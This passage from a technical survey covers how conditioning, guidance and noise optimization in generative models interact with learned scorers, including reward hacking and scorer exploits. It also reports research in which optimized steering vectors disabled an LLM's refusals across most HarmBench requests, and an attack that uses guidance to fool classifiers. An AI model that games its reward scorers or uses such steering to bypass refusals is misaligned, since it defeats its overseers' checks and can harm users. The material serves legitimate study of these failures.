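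O'Mahoney and colleagues attribute the early endings to the larger push that a distant target gives to each step of generation. But the out-of-range target can't be the whole explanation, because another version had 0.53 early endings with a target of 1, which was within the training range. That version used a different formula to convert rewards into returns.

### What the data must cover

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove when a policy delivers the return a user requests. Let α be the smallest share of recorded runs, from any starting state, that achieved exactly the requested return. Let ε be the largest chance that an action has something other than its usual result. The task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the program lowers the target by exactly the reward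 earned. Then

requested return − average return achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

For a 10-step task with ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2 out of a possible 10. If only one run in 1,000 achieved the requested return, the bound is about 100, which is useless because the shortfall cannot exceed 10. When every action's result is fully predictable, ε is zero and the policy achieves any return that the data contain for every starting state.

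If the target is above every recorded return, α is zero and the theorem provides no guarantee. The theorem doesn't predict failure either, so it is consistent with both the success on Seaquest and the collapse of RvS.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. With limited data, the policy's learning errors matter more as α shrinks, and α can be tiny even in a fully predictable world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a task with two branches. One gives a reward of 1 per step for an action that the recorded player takes a tenth of the time. The other gives 0.5 per step for an action the player takes half the time. The first branch is better, but a total of 3 is about 16 times as likely to come from the second, since 0.5⁶ is about 16 times 0.1³. Asking for 3 therefore favors the worse branch. Only the better branch can produce a total above H/2, where H is the number of steps, and collecting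 a run like that takes on the order of 10 to the power H/2 attempts, or ten billion for 20 steps.

A simulation showed the same problem. A moving point earned 1 in a goal region and lost 1 in a ring around it. The recorded runs were random walks, and those that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring, so few, if any, ended with a positive total. The return-conditioned policies never learned to achieve a positive total. They did well when the reward instead rose gradually towards the goal.

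Dynamic programming, the usual alternative, learns the value of individual steps and can combine good parts of different runs, which return conditioning generally can't do. On simulated mazes that required combining runs, the methods based on dynamic programming did much better. The return-conditioned policies did well on a pen-handling task with only 25 good but imperfect human demonstrations.

### Targets that select for luck

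If outcomes depend on chance, a return target can fail even when the data cover it. Suppose a safe action always pays 1, while a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 5. The gamble is worth

0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5

on average. Suppose also that the recorded player chose each action half the time. Every run that earned 10 was a gamble, so by Bayes' rule

P(gamble | return of 10) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

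A policy asked for 10 always gambles, and its average return is −3.5, compared with −1.25 for the recorded player.

A target return of 10 is within the training distribution, since one recorded run in 20 earned exactly 10 and the player gambled in half of all runs. More data wouldn't help, because the policy has already learned the correct conditional probability. The scorer is also correct, since those runs did earn 10. The error comes from treating a lucky result as evidence of how to get it again. In the terms of Brandfonbrener and colleagues, coverage holds with α = 0.05, but the gamble makes ε equal to 0.1. The bound on the shortfall is then 2.2 times the full range of returns, so it doesn't rule out any outcome.

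Requesting a lower return works better. Requesting at least 1 selects all the safe runs and the winning gambles, so the policy gambles one time in 11 and earns 0.59 on average. Requesting exactly 1 selects only the safe action.

That solution depends on the payoffs. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses an environment in which one of the gambles can also pay exactly 1. Of the recorded runs that earned 1, two thirds took the safe action, which pays 1, and a third took a gamble worth −2.5 on average. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore earns an average of (2 × 1 − 2.5)/3, or about −0.17. In the paper's test, the best average a decision transformer achieved was −0.02.

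In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, no target removes the bias. Suppose the recorded player takes a good action 1% of the time, which succeeds 99% of the time, and otherwise takes a bad action, which succeeds 1% of the time. Each action then produces half of all successes. Asking for success raises the success rate from 2% to 50%, about half the 99% that always taking the good action would achieve.

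Paster and colleagues prove that a policy trained this way can reliably reach a goal if and only if knowing that a run succeeded doesn't change the odds of what the environment did along the way. Earning 10 fails this test because the gamble paid off in every run that earned 10.

Their method, ESPER, sorts recorded runs into groups. Training pushes the grouping to reflect which actions the player chose but not how chance events turned out. ESPER then labels each run with its group's average return instead of its own. In the simple example, safe runs would get 1 and gambles −3.5, so requesting the highest label would produce the safe action. Out of a maximum average of 1, ESPER scored 0.99 at Connect Four against a partly random opponent and 0.81 at the puzzle game 2048, compared with 0.80 and 0.57 for a decision transformer. Paster and colleagues note that most standard tests are nearly deterministic,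 which hides the problem.

### When a learned scorer sets the target

In the cases so far, the environment supplied the returns, and no search used a learned scorer. Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, study how to find a design, such as a picture or a protein, with the highest possible score, given only a fixed set of designs with known scores. Training a scorer on this set and then searching for designs it rates highly tends to find designs that it overrates. When the task was to draw the thickest handwritten digit, a search over pixels often filled in areas outside the digit, so the result no longer looked like one.

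A Model Inversion Network works in the opposite direction. It is a generator G that takes a desired score y and a random vector z, and produces a design. The search is then over the generator's inputs:

maximize over y and z: r(G(y, z))

subject to: |y − r(G(y, z))| ≤ ε₁ and log p(z) > ε₂

Here r is the learned scorer, and p is the distribution that supplied z during training. The target score may exceed every score in the dataset, but only if the scorer's rating of the result roughly matches the target. The second condition excludes improbable values of z.

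The constrained search produced thick digits that were still recognizable. For requests that also specified the digit, the average thickness score was 237.6, compared with 149.0 in the dataset. Asking for the highest recorded score without the constrained search sometimes gave invalid digits, so a target at the edge of the data wasn't automatically safe.

Kumar and Levine also asked for faces as young as possible. After training only on faces over 15, the network produced faces that looked 13.6 years old on average and 12.2 at the youngest, based on comparisons by 13 people. After training on faces over 25, the average was 26.2 and the minimum 23.9. Because people judged the ages, the extrapolation was real, but it covered only a few years.

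The constraints leave some room for exploits. The generator and the scorer learn from the same data and may share errors. The search also still prefers designs that the scorer overrates among the acceptable ones. If p is a standard Gaussian, the limit on z also allows the all-zeros vector, the untypical input that Tang and colleagues warned about.

### How far a diffusion model can follow a target

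Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, calculate what a higher target costs. They train a scorer on a small labeled dataset and use it to label a much larger one. A diffusion model then learns to produce samples for any given label, and a user asks for the label a. Their basic theory assumes that real data vary in only d of D possible dimensions, like points on a flat sheet in a room. The true reward rises steadily in one direction along the sheet, and may drop sharply for samples that leave it. The shortfall then has three parts:

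a − average true reward ≤ scorer error + diffusion error on the sheet + loss from leaving the sheet

A higher target, a, can increase all three terms. In a special case where the spread of the data is known, the upper limit on the middle term is proportional to a × max(a, d). This limit grows in proportion to the target up to about d and with the square of the target after that, so doubling an already large target quadruples the limit. The limit shrinks only with the sixth root of the amount of unlabeled data, so halving it takes 64 times as much data.

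In a simulation with d = 16 and D = 64, the true reward at first rose almost in proportion to the target, then fell as the target kept rising and the samples moved off the sheet.

The same problem remains without a separate scorer. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) derives a guarantee for a diffusion model that learns directly from labeled data, in which the shortfall still depends on how much the requested samples differ from the data.

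Yuan and colleagues also tested the trade-off on Stable Diffusion. To have a known true reward, they used the output of an image classifier with a random final layer, which turned out to favor colorful natural scenes. They trained a scorer to predict this reward on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, and used the scorer's gradient to steer Stable Diffusion towards targets from 1 to 16. Higher targets raised the predicted reward but also widened the gap between predicted and true reward. In example pictures, colors became more vivid while image quality declined. Part of the gap was probably unrelated to the target, since even ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures differ a lot from the photographs used to train the scorer.

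The formula for the steering explains why a distant target is risky:

push = (a − r(x)) / σ² × gradient of r at x

If the scorer currently predicts 1, a target of 16 pushes the picture 15 times as hard as a target of 2. Stable Diffusion never trained on these targets, so 16 isn't a strange input to it in the way that an extreme return is to RvS. The larger target moves the picture further along the scorer's gradient. The strength of this push also depends on σ, which sets the guidance scale.

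### Planning with latent goals

A latent goal describes a desired situation rather than a total reward. *Planning with Goal-Conditioned Policies* (2019) uses latent goals for long tasks where the policy acts on images. A policy that reaches nearby goals may fail on a distant one, so a planner searches the latent space for a chain of subgoals. The planner uses the policy's own estimate of whether the policy can get from one subgoal to the next, so it doesn't have to predict every image along the way.

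This makes the reachability estimate a learned scorer. Many points in a latent space may correspond to no real situation, and the estimate can be badly wrong there. An unrestricted planner could choose an impossible subgoal because the network wrongly rates it as easy to reach from both sides. The policy would then pursue something that can't exist. A likelihood penalty makes such choices more expensive:

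maximize over z₁, …, z_k: Σ reachability(zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ) + λ Σ log p(zᵢ)

Each zᵢ is a subgoal, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose p is a standard Gaussian, and the planner overrates a point 4 standard deviations from the center by 5. The penalty at this point is λ × 4²/2, or 8λ, higher than at the center, so it cancels the error if λ is at least 0.625. An error of 50 would require a λ of 6.25, which might also rule out unusual but real subgoals. Without a penalty, even a small error can change which plan is chosen. The right strength therefore depends on how wrong the reachability estimate can be, which can't be determined from likelihood alone.

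*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) tests a related planner that searches over actions, with the goal fixed in advance. A world model, a network that predicts the effects of actions, estimates where a plan will end, and the planner chooses actions that bring that endpoint close to the goal in latent space. This succeeded in 91.0% of trials on four simulated tasks. Adding a second term that compares the predicted final state with the desired one raised the rate to 96.5%, or 11 more successes in 200 trials. Latent similarity was a good guide in most trials, but this is a weaker test of the latent space than a search over subgoals would be, because the planner can't choose a goal that the networks evaluate incorrectly.

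### Incompetence, luck-seeking and exploits

An engineer can tell the possible failures apart by running the policy many times and comparing its average score with the requested score and an independent measure of quality.

| Failure | When an extreme request causes it | What the measurements show | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | The data don't cover the target, but the network still responds to it | The score and true quality both fall | A lower target, or training that links high targets to the best recorded actions |
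| Luck-seeking | The runs that achieved the target did so partly by chance | A few runs reach the target, but the average is far below it | Targets based on the average result of a type of behavior |
| Exploit | The data contain exploits with high scores, or the search follows a learned scorer | The score rises but true quality doesn't | A better scorer, or a tighter limit on the search |

Return conditioning on its own mostly causes the first two failures. Raising the target gives the policy no new information about which outputs the scorer overrates, so the strange behavior that results isn't especially likely to score well. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that their policy needs no special protection against scoring errors because it doesn't optimize a learned function. For the same reason, the collapse of RvS doesn't fit the adversarial view, which predicts strange outputs that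 score highly.

A return target within the training range can still select cheating if only cheating runs in the data reached that total, just as conditioning on success can. Chen and colleagues warn that someone who designs the rewards maliciously could cause unintended behavior this way. Their policy cannot distinguish a high return earned by good work from one caused by a scoring error.

The walking robot is harder to classify. If true quality means only matching the chosen velocity, the extreme target improved quality. If it also includes staying upright, the reward left out something important, and the increase in early endings counts against the gain.

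## Whether guidance conditions a model or attacks the scorer that guides it

Yuan and colleagues guided Stable Diffusion by pushing it along a scorer's gradient. The usual derivation starts from Bayes' rule and treats guidance as a way of conditioning the model. On the adversarial view, the same pushes are an attack on the scorer.

### From denoising to guidance

A diffusion model learns from pictures mixed with random noise. Training takes a picture x₀ and Gaussian noise ε and combines them:

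x_t = √α_t × x₀ + √(1 − α_t) × ε

As the step number t rises, α_t falls from 1 to 0, so the picture gradually disappears. A network learns to predict the noise ε from the noisy picture x_t. During generation, each step uses this prediction to remove a little noise, then usually adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. Dividing the predicted noise by −√(1 − α_t) gives an estimate of the gradient of log p(x_t), the direction in which the noisy picture's probability increases fastest. Specialists call this gradient the "score", but it is unrelated to a scorer's rating.

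Suppose a user wants a picture of class y, such as a corgi. Bayes' rule gives

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) × p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and p(y) drops out of the gradient because it doesn't depend on the picture. Adding a factor s, the guidance scale, gives classifier guidance:

guided gradient = ∇ log p(x_t) + s × ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The first term comes from the diffusion model and the second from a separate classifier, and the weights of both stay fixed. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021), an unguided denoising step draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, and guidance shifts the mean by s × Σ × ∇ log p(y | x_t). This shift is approximate because it treats the classifier's log-probability as linear over the short distance that one step covers.

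With s = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule. A larger s is meant to produce a sharper distribution, proportional to p(x) × p(y | x)ˢ. If two pictures are equally probable under the diffusion model, and the classifier gives the first a 90% chance of being a corgi and the second a 30% chance, the first is 3 times as likely as the second at s = 1 and 59,049 times as likely at s = 10. This is the exponential reweighting that Korbak and colleagues analyzed, with log p(y | x) as the score and 1/s as β.

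The sampler doesn't quite reach that target, because it applies the power s to unfinished pictures. Suppose a noisy picture is equally likely to end up as a corgi or a beagle, and every finished picture is clearly one or the other. Each finished picture then has a corgi probability of 0 or 1, and raising that to the power s doesn't change it, so the noisy picture should keep a weight of 1/2 at any scale. At s = 10, the sampler instead gives it a weight of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1/1,000. A high scale therefore steers the sampler away from noisy pictures whose class is still undecided, including many that would have become good corgis.

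Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, observed this avoidance directly in data made up of single numbers clustered around −1 and 1. As they raised the guidance scale, the paths from noise to data bent further away from the boundary between the classes. The classifier largely determined the result in this small example. When they replaced a flexible classifier with a linear one, keeping the diffusion model and starting noise the same, the paths changed completely, and at a scale of 1 many samples meant for one cluster ended up in the other.

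### Better pictures, less variety

Dhariwal and Nichol tested guidance on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using a classifier trained on noisy pictures. They first guided a model that had no class information. At a scale of 1, the classifier gave the finished pictures about a 50% chance of belonging to the requested class, but they didn't look like that class to a person. At higher scales, the classifier's probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures did match the class. The classifier was therefore most misleading at the low scale, whereas if guidance simply exploited the classifier, one would expect it to be more misleading at higher scales.

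The table gives their results for 256 by 256 pixel pictures. FID measures how much generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones in features computed by the image classifier Inception. A lower FID is better. The Inception Score is higher when Inception classifies each picture confidently and the set covers many classes. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall within the range of real ones, and recall is the share of real pictures that fall within the range of generated ones.

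| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No class label | None | 26.21 | 39.70 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| No class label | 1 | 33.03 | 32.92 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| No class label | 10 | 12.00 | 95.41 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Given the class label | None | 10.94 | 100.98 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Given the class label | 1 | 4.59 | 186.70 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Given the class label | 10 | 9.11 | 283.92 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

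The best FID, 4.59, beat the 6.95 of BigGAN-deep, then a leading image generator of the older type. But as precision rose, recall fell, dropping from 0.63 to 0.32 in the model that received the label.

### The objection and the classifier-free answer

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) pointed out that following a classifier's gradient during sampling could be seen as an adversarial attack on that classifier. FID and the Inception Score both depend on a classifier too, so they might have improved because the pictures had become better at fooling classifiers. Their classifier, Inception, isn't the one that guides the sampling, but changes that fool one network often fool another.

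To find out, Ho and Salimans removed the classifier. They trained one diffusion network on labeled pictures and withheld the label at random, for example in 10% of cases, so the network learned to predict noise both with the label c and without it. During generation, they combined the two predictions:

guided noise = (1 + w) × ε(x_t, c) − w × ε(x_t)

The weight w sets the strength, and w = 0 means no guidance. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), so the difference between the two predictions plays the role of the classifier's gradient. On ImageNet pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, with 256 denoising steps, the results were:

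| Weight w | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.27 | 82.45 |
| 0.3 | 2.43 | 158.47 |
| 1 | 7.86 | 297.98 |
| 4 | 21.53 | 421.03 |

The best FID without a classifier was better than the 2.97 that Dhariwal and Nichol achieved with one at the same image size, and the trade-off had the same shape. Guidance can therefore improve classifier-based metrics without using any classifier's gradient, which is good evidence that the improvement did not come only from an attack.

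Ho and Salimans also argue that the predictions of an unconstrained network are generally not the gradient of any function, so there is no classifier that these steps could be attacking. This argument is weaker because it relies on the network being imperfect. With perfect noise predictions, the steps would be exactly the gradient of the implicit classifier. The argument also has little bearing on other scorers, since a picture can fool a preference model even if nobody used that model's gradient to make it.

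### What a high guidance weight still does

Ho and Salimans noticed that strongly guided pictures have saturated colors, which some preference models score more highly. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports tests on Stable Diffusion XL, using the scale ω = 1 + w. For a picture of an astronaut riding a horse, the score from the preference model HPS v2 rose from 31.45 at ω = 5.5 to 32.23 at 10, 32.57 at 15 and 32.60 at 20, although the quality had begun to decline. Over a larger set of prompts, most of the scorers tested, including ImageReward, also gave higher scores at higher scales within this range, but PickScore and the Aesthetic Score did not. An engineer who tuned only ω to maximize HPS v2 would therefore find an exploit by searching over a single number, without using any gradient.

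This bias can also make new guidance methods look better than they are. *Guidance Matters* splits each method's guidance into a component parallel to classifier-free guidance and one perpendicular to it. The parallel component gives an effective scale, and classifier-free guidance run at that scale is a fair baseline. All eight methods tested won less often against this baseline than against classifier-free guidance at its default scale. One of the eight was a decoy, designed to raise preference scores without improving the pictures. Another, which removes oversaturation, couldn't compete even with the default, possibly because the scorers give higher scores to saturated color.

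According to *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), preference models also favor attractive faces, even when the pictures have visible flaws. Generators tuned to these preferences can produce an attractive face even when it contradicts the user's description. The same preference models now commonly guide sampling, so guidance could pass the bias to a generator without retraining it.

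A high guidance weight can also do damage unrelated to a scorer. On CIFAR-10, Zhao and Schwing found that FID worsened from 1.85 at ω = 1 to 16.34 at ω = 4. The classes in this dataset are easy to tell apart, so stronger guidance mostly reduced variety. A second network, trained to move samples towards similar real pictures, lowered the FID at ω = 4 to 7.49.

### Classifiers that never trained on noise

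Training a classifier on noisy pictures takes extra work, so many engineers use one trained only on clean pictures. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the finished picture, x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) × ε(x_t)) / √α_t, and the classifier rates that estimate. The gradient of the rating then passes back through both networks. This approach, called training-free guidance, tests whether a frozen generator filters out changes that only fool the classifier.

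Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* that the filter is incomplete. They used ResNet-50, a standard classifier, to guide a diffusion model towards a kind of blue bird. In a failed run, the classifier's loss still fell to a low level, even though the picture didn't show what the user wanted.

Their explanation rests on a proof about noise. Take any loss between 0 and C, however jagged, and average it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The slope of the averaged loss can't exceed

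C × √(2/π) / σ

This is about 0.8C when σ is 1 and 8C when σ is 0.1. A classifier trained on noisy pictures approximates such an average, so a tiny change to the picture can't alter its output much. A classifier trained on clean pictures has no such limit. The protection weakens near the end of generation, when little noise remains, and a trained network only approximates the average. The proof therefore explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee that guidance is safe.

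Shen and colleagues also followed each classifier's gradient for 1,000 steps from a random background, without a diffusion model. The noise-trained classifier produced an image resembling the target bird, while ResNet-50 produced no recognizable object. Averaging ResNet-50's gradient over ten random shifts, crops and color changes brought out the bird's color and shape, presumably because a change that fools the classifier in one version of the image often fails in another.

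Shen and colleagues combined this averaging with a better step size and tested it with CLIP as the guide. They measured the results with a larger CLIP model to avoid rewarding pictures that only exploited errors in the guide. The match between picture and text scored 27.7, compared with 25.9 for the best earlier method. The two CLIP models may share errors, but FID also improved on a separate test with faces. Shen and colleagues left out the averaging when they guided a simulated person to a target around obstacles, a task where the score was a simple formula based on distances and there was no neural network to exploit.

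Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, reached a more hopeful result with small classifiers. On photographs of faces, a classifier trained on clean pictures was reduced to guessing before a quarter of the noise steps had passed. Guiding directly with its gradient pushed the pictures so far off course that the sampler produced nothing usable. Vaeth and colleagues then applied the classifier to the estimated finished picture and replaced each gradient g with a running average:

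v_t = 0.99 × v_(t−1) + 0.01 × g

The average keeps directions that persist from step to step and cancels those that keep changing. With this averaging, the clean-trained classifier produced faces closer to real ones of the requested class than the noise-trained classifier did.

In a second test, the goal was to generate baseballs rather than other sports balls. The share classified as baseballs rose from 29.6% to 91.1%. This share was measured with the same classifier that guided generation, so the increase alone could reflect an exploit. But the FID measured against real baseballs also improved, from 155.2 to 18.5, and imperceptible changes to the images would be very unlikely to produce that improvement. The evidence is weaker for larger pictures of faces, where the classifier labeled over 99% as female even though the male faces had changed only slightly.

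### Training the classifier to resist attack

A more direct remedy is to train the guiding classifier on attacks. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) note in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* that ordinary training checks a classifier's answers but not its gradients. Two equally accurate classifiers can have very different gradients, and guidance uses only the gradients. They added noise to each training picture, used the classifier's gradients to alter it until the classifier got it wrong, then trained the classifier to label the altered picture correctly.

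On 128-by-128-pixel ImageNet pictures, this improved FID from 2.97 to 2.85 and precision from 0.78 to 0.82, while recall fell from 0.59 to 0.56. A higher guidance scale also trades recall for precision, so those two changes don't prove that the gradients were better. A survey provides better evidence: people compared pictures made from the same noise and class label, and clearly preferred those guided by the attack-trained classifier. But if ordinary classifier guidance were mainly an attack, a classifier that resists attacks should have changed the metrics far more. The noise-trained classifier's gradients were probably mostly useful already.

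### Guidance that is meant to deceive

The formula for guidance can also be used to fool the classifier. An existing attack prompts a diffusion model for one class, such as a burger, and adds the classifier's gradient for another, such as a banana. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) classes this attack as a form of classifier guidance because it adds the same term with a different label.

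A test of the attack with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ResNet-50 generated 2,000 pictures, which looked almost the same as those made without the attack. ResNet-50 misclassified 99.6% of them. Eight other classifiers misclassified between 26% and 35%, compared with 3% to 11% of a set of ordinary photographs. The attack therefore exploited errors that were largely specific to ResNet-50.

This happens partly because the two instructions conflict. The prompt keeps the picture close to a burger, so the easiest way to raise the banana probability is a change that people can't see. In ordinary guidance, the prompt and the classifier usually target the same thing. But Collins and colleagues note that guidance with a clean-trained classifier often fails in the same way even when nobody intends an attack. The picture looks natural and doesn't show the requested class, but the classifier still gives that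 class a high probability.

Their own method, NatADiff, averages the gradient over altered versions of the picture, as Shen and colleagues do. It also steers the diffusion model towards a prompt that names both classes. The other eight classifiers then misclassified 37% to 60% of the pictures, which often contained visible features of the wrong class. Averaging had removed many of the invisible changes, but the attack could still exploit other errors that the classifiers shared, such as relying on misleading context.

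### Steering a language model's activations

The same idea works for text. *Plug and Play Language Models*, by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2020), steers the frozen language model GPT-2 with a small classifier that recognizes an attribute a, such as a topic or a positive tone. Before each new token, the method adds a change Δ to the activations H that the model has stored for the earlier text. Activations are the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A few gradient steps choose the change:

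maximize over Δ: log p(a | H + Δ) − λ KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

Here p_old and p_new are the model's probabilities for the next token before and after the change. Dathathri and colleagues warn that without restraints, the text soon degenerates into something like the adversarial examples that fool image classifiers. One restraint is the KL term. The other, meant to keep the text fluent, is to draw the next token with probability proportional to p_new^γ × p_old^(1−γ), with γ a little below 1.

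Suppose steering raises an odd token's probability from one in a million to 0.5, while a sensible token stays at 0.3. With γ = 0.9, the odd token's weight falls to about 0.13 and the sensible token's remains 0.3, so the odd token goes from being the favorite to less than half as likely as the sensible one. The restraint makes strange text rarer but doesn't rule it out.

In *One-shot Optimized Steering Vectors Mediate Safety-relevant Behaviors in LLMs*, Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) later used gradient descent to optimize steering vectors, each on a single training example, and added each vector to the model's activations throughout a text. A vector optimized to stop a model from refusing also worked on other requests, with a success rate of 96.9% on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Vectors optimized to make a model write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated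 questions.

A vector with so many free parameters could easily have fitted its one example and had no effect on other inputs. It generalized, which suggests the search had found a behavior the frozen model already contained. As with adversarial suffixes, the objective was the probability of text the searcher wanted, so these results show what behavior a search over activations can elicit, but they don't test whether the search would exploit errors in a preference model.

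## Whether optimized noise should be constrained at the input or at the output

Guidance pushes a picture along a scorer's gradient while the model is generating it. Noise optimization changes only the random numbers that go into the generation process. To prevent exploits, an engineer can restrict those numbers (the input) or limit how far the finished picture may depart from an ordinary one (the output). Researchers disagree about which restriction works better.

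### Climbing the score through a frozen sampler

Each denoising step computes a slightly cleaner picture from the current one:

x_(t−1) = a_t × x_t − b_t × ε(x_t) + σ_t × z_t

Here ε(x_t) is the noise that the network predicts, a_t and b_t are fixed numbers, and z_t is fresh random noise. A deterministic sampler sets σ_t to zero, so the starting noise alone determines the picture. Other samplers add fresh noise, but replaying a run with the same noise gives the same picture. Either way, the picture is a fixed function M(z) of all the random numbers used.

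Direct Noise Optimization, the method of Tang and colleagues, repeatedly moves z a small distance ℓ along the gradient of the score:

z ← z + ℓ × ∇ r(M(z))

Tang and colleagues prove that small enough steps never lower the average score over random starting points, and that they raise it unless the gradient is already zero at almost all of those points. The proof assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with z. It concerns only the score, so it would also hold for a scorer that gave blank pictures high scores.

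The search stops improving when the picture reaches a peak of the score, when changing the noise no longer changes the picture, or when the score increases only in directions the generator can't move the picture. Tang and colleagues illustrate the last case with a frozen generator that only produces points on a horizontal line and a scorer that rewards height, so the search can't improve the score at all.

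The constraint blocked very little with Stable Diffusion. Five minutes of search raised the average Aesthetic Score from 5.367 to 8.587, close to the 8.940 that another team had reached by training weights for about 12 hours.

Tang and colleagues distinguish two types of reward hacking. In the first, the scorer has a shortcut, and the pictures score highly while looking much like ordinary ones. In the second, which they call out-of-distribution reward hacking, the generator stops producing the kind of output it learned. Their defenses address only the second type. To demonstrate it, they trained a small diffusion model on points in a ring, then rewarded samples for being close to a point outside the ring. After 1,000 steps, every sample had left the ring, although the scorer was exact and the weights hadn't changed.

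### Why the densest noise vector never occurs

Stable Diffusion v1.5 starts a 512-by-512-pixel image from 16,384 independent Gaussian numbers. Their squares average 1, so the vector they form usually has a length close to √16,384, or 128. More than 99% of random draws have a length between 126 and 130.

The probability density is nevertheless highest at the all-zeros vector, where it is e⁸¹⁹² times as high as at a length of 128. Random draws never land there because there is so little space near zero. The chance of drawing a vector of length r is proportional to

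r^16383 × exp(−r²/2)

The first factor reflects the amount of space at that distance, and the second is the density. Their product peaks at a distance of almost exactly 128, so ordinary noise lies in a thin shell far from the densest point, which is zero. A penalty on low density would therefore pull the noise towards zero. When Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the all-zeros vector, the picture showed nothing recognizable.

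Fixing the length at 128 isn't enough either. A vector of 16,384 ones has exactly that length, but no random draw looks like it.

### Testing whether noise still looks random

Tang and colleagues use two tests that catch both of these vectors. They cut z into m pieces of k numbers each, usually pairs, and compute

M₁ = ‖average of zᵢ‖

M₂ = ‖average of zᵢzᵢᵀ − I‖

where zᵢ is a piece and I is the identity matrix. M₁ checks that the pieces average out to zero. M₂ checks that the numbers have the right spread and that those within a piece are uncorrelated. Standard inequalities then limit how likely a random vector is to deviate this much. For the mean, the limit is

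p₁ = 2 × exp(−m × M₁² / 2k)

A similar formula gives p₂ for the covariance. With 8,192 pairs, the all-ones vector has an M₁ of √2 and a p₁ of 2e⁻⁴⁰⁹⁶. The all-zeros vector passes the mean test, but its p₂ is about e⁻⁶⁵⁰.

A vector could also have a pattern that these particular pairs don't reveal. Shuffling Gaussian noise gives equally probable Gaussian noise, so Tang and colleagues repeat the tests on 100 random shuffles and treat the lowest probability as a warning sign. For the search itself, they use an average over shuffles Π, which changes more smoothly:

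maximize over z: r(M(z)) + γ × E[ log p₁(Πz) + log p₂(Πz) ]

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty.

Averaging over shuffles makes the penalty the same for any two vectors that contain the same numbers in a different order. Sorting an ordinary noise vector from lowest to highest wouldn't change the penalty, yet the diffusion model never trained on such a smooth pattern. The penalty mainly controls the overall mean and spread.

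*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) restricts each update instead of using the penalty, so it needs no γ. Before each step, it projects the score's gradient onto a set of vectors that resemble white noise, which has no pattern across positions. This restricts only the individual steps, so the vector they add up to may still be unusual.

### When the score contradicts the prompt

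To provoke failures, Tang and colleagues asked for a black animal while maximizing the picture's brightness, or for a white animal while maximizing darkness. They averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. CLIP and a second model rated how well each picture matched its prompt.

The penalty slowed the search slightly, but the pictures matched their prompts much better throughout. After about 20 steps of one run without it, the noise had become extremely improbable and the black duck looked blue. Tang and colleagues also compared example pictures at nearly the same brightness or darkness, which matters because a penalty can look effective simply by weakening the search. The animal more often had the wrong color without the penalty. With it, the search could make the whole background bright or dark instead.

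When Tang and colleagues optimized a learned scorer (Aesthetic Score, HPS v2 or PickScore), the noise became improbable much more slowly, and they used a penalty a tenth as strong. They checked each search with the two scorers it wasn't optimizing. HPS v2 and PickScore fell during searches for a higher Aesthetic Score unless the penalty was applied. The penalty helped, but if the Aesthetic Score rises by more than 3 points and the other scores merely don't fall, much of the rise is probably an exploit.

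The comparisons by Zhai and colleagues support this reading. They ran Direct Noise Optimization with the noise penalty unless they stated otherwise, and the method still produced the picture without a fly. When they maximized darkness for a prompt that included a white cat, the image was almost completely black and the cat was missing.

### The argument for constraining the picture

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the constraint has to apply to the picture. Their method, MIRA, has this objective:

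maximize over z: r(x₀) − β × KL( p(x₀ | z) ‖ p(x₀ | z₀) )

Here x₀ is the finished picture, z₀ is the original noise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. They argue that two noise vectors can be close together and still lead to very different pictures, and they prove this for a simple process that multiplies a number by θ at each step and adds noise with standard deviation σ. If θ is greater than 1, then after many steps

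KL ≈ (θ² − 1) / (2σ²) × (z₁ − z₂)²

With σ = 1, the multiplier in front of the squared distance is 1.5 for θ = 2 and 49.5 for θ = 10. It can be arbitrarily large, so no single limit on distance is safe for every generator. For any one generator, though, θ is fixed, and halving the distance cuts the divergence to a quarter. The proof therefore doesn't rule out limits on noise, but it shows that setting one requires knowing how sensitive the generator is.

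The proof is also of little relevance to the penalty that Tang and colleagues use, which measures how unusual the noise is rather than how far it has moved. Two independent random draws are typically about 181 apart, even though neither is unusual.

There is also a kind of closeness that does carry over from noise to pictures. Suppose a search produces a distribution of noise vectors instead of a single one. Passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the KL divergence between them, so

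KL(new pictures ‖ ordinary pictures) ≤ KL(new noise ‖ Gaussian noise)

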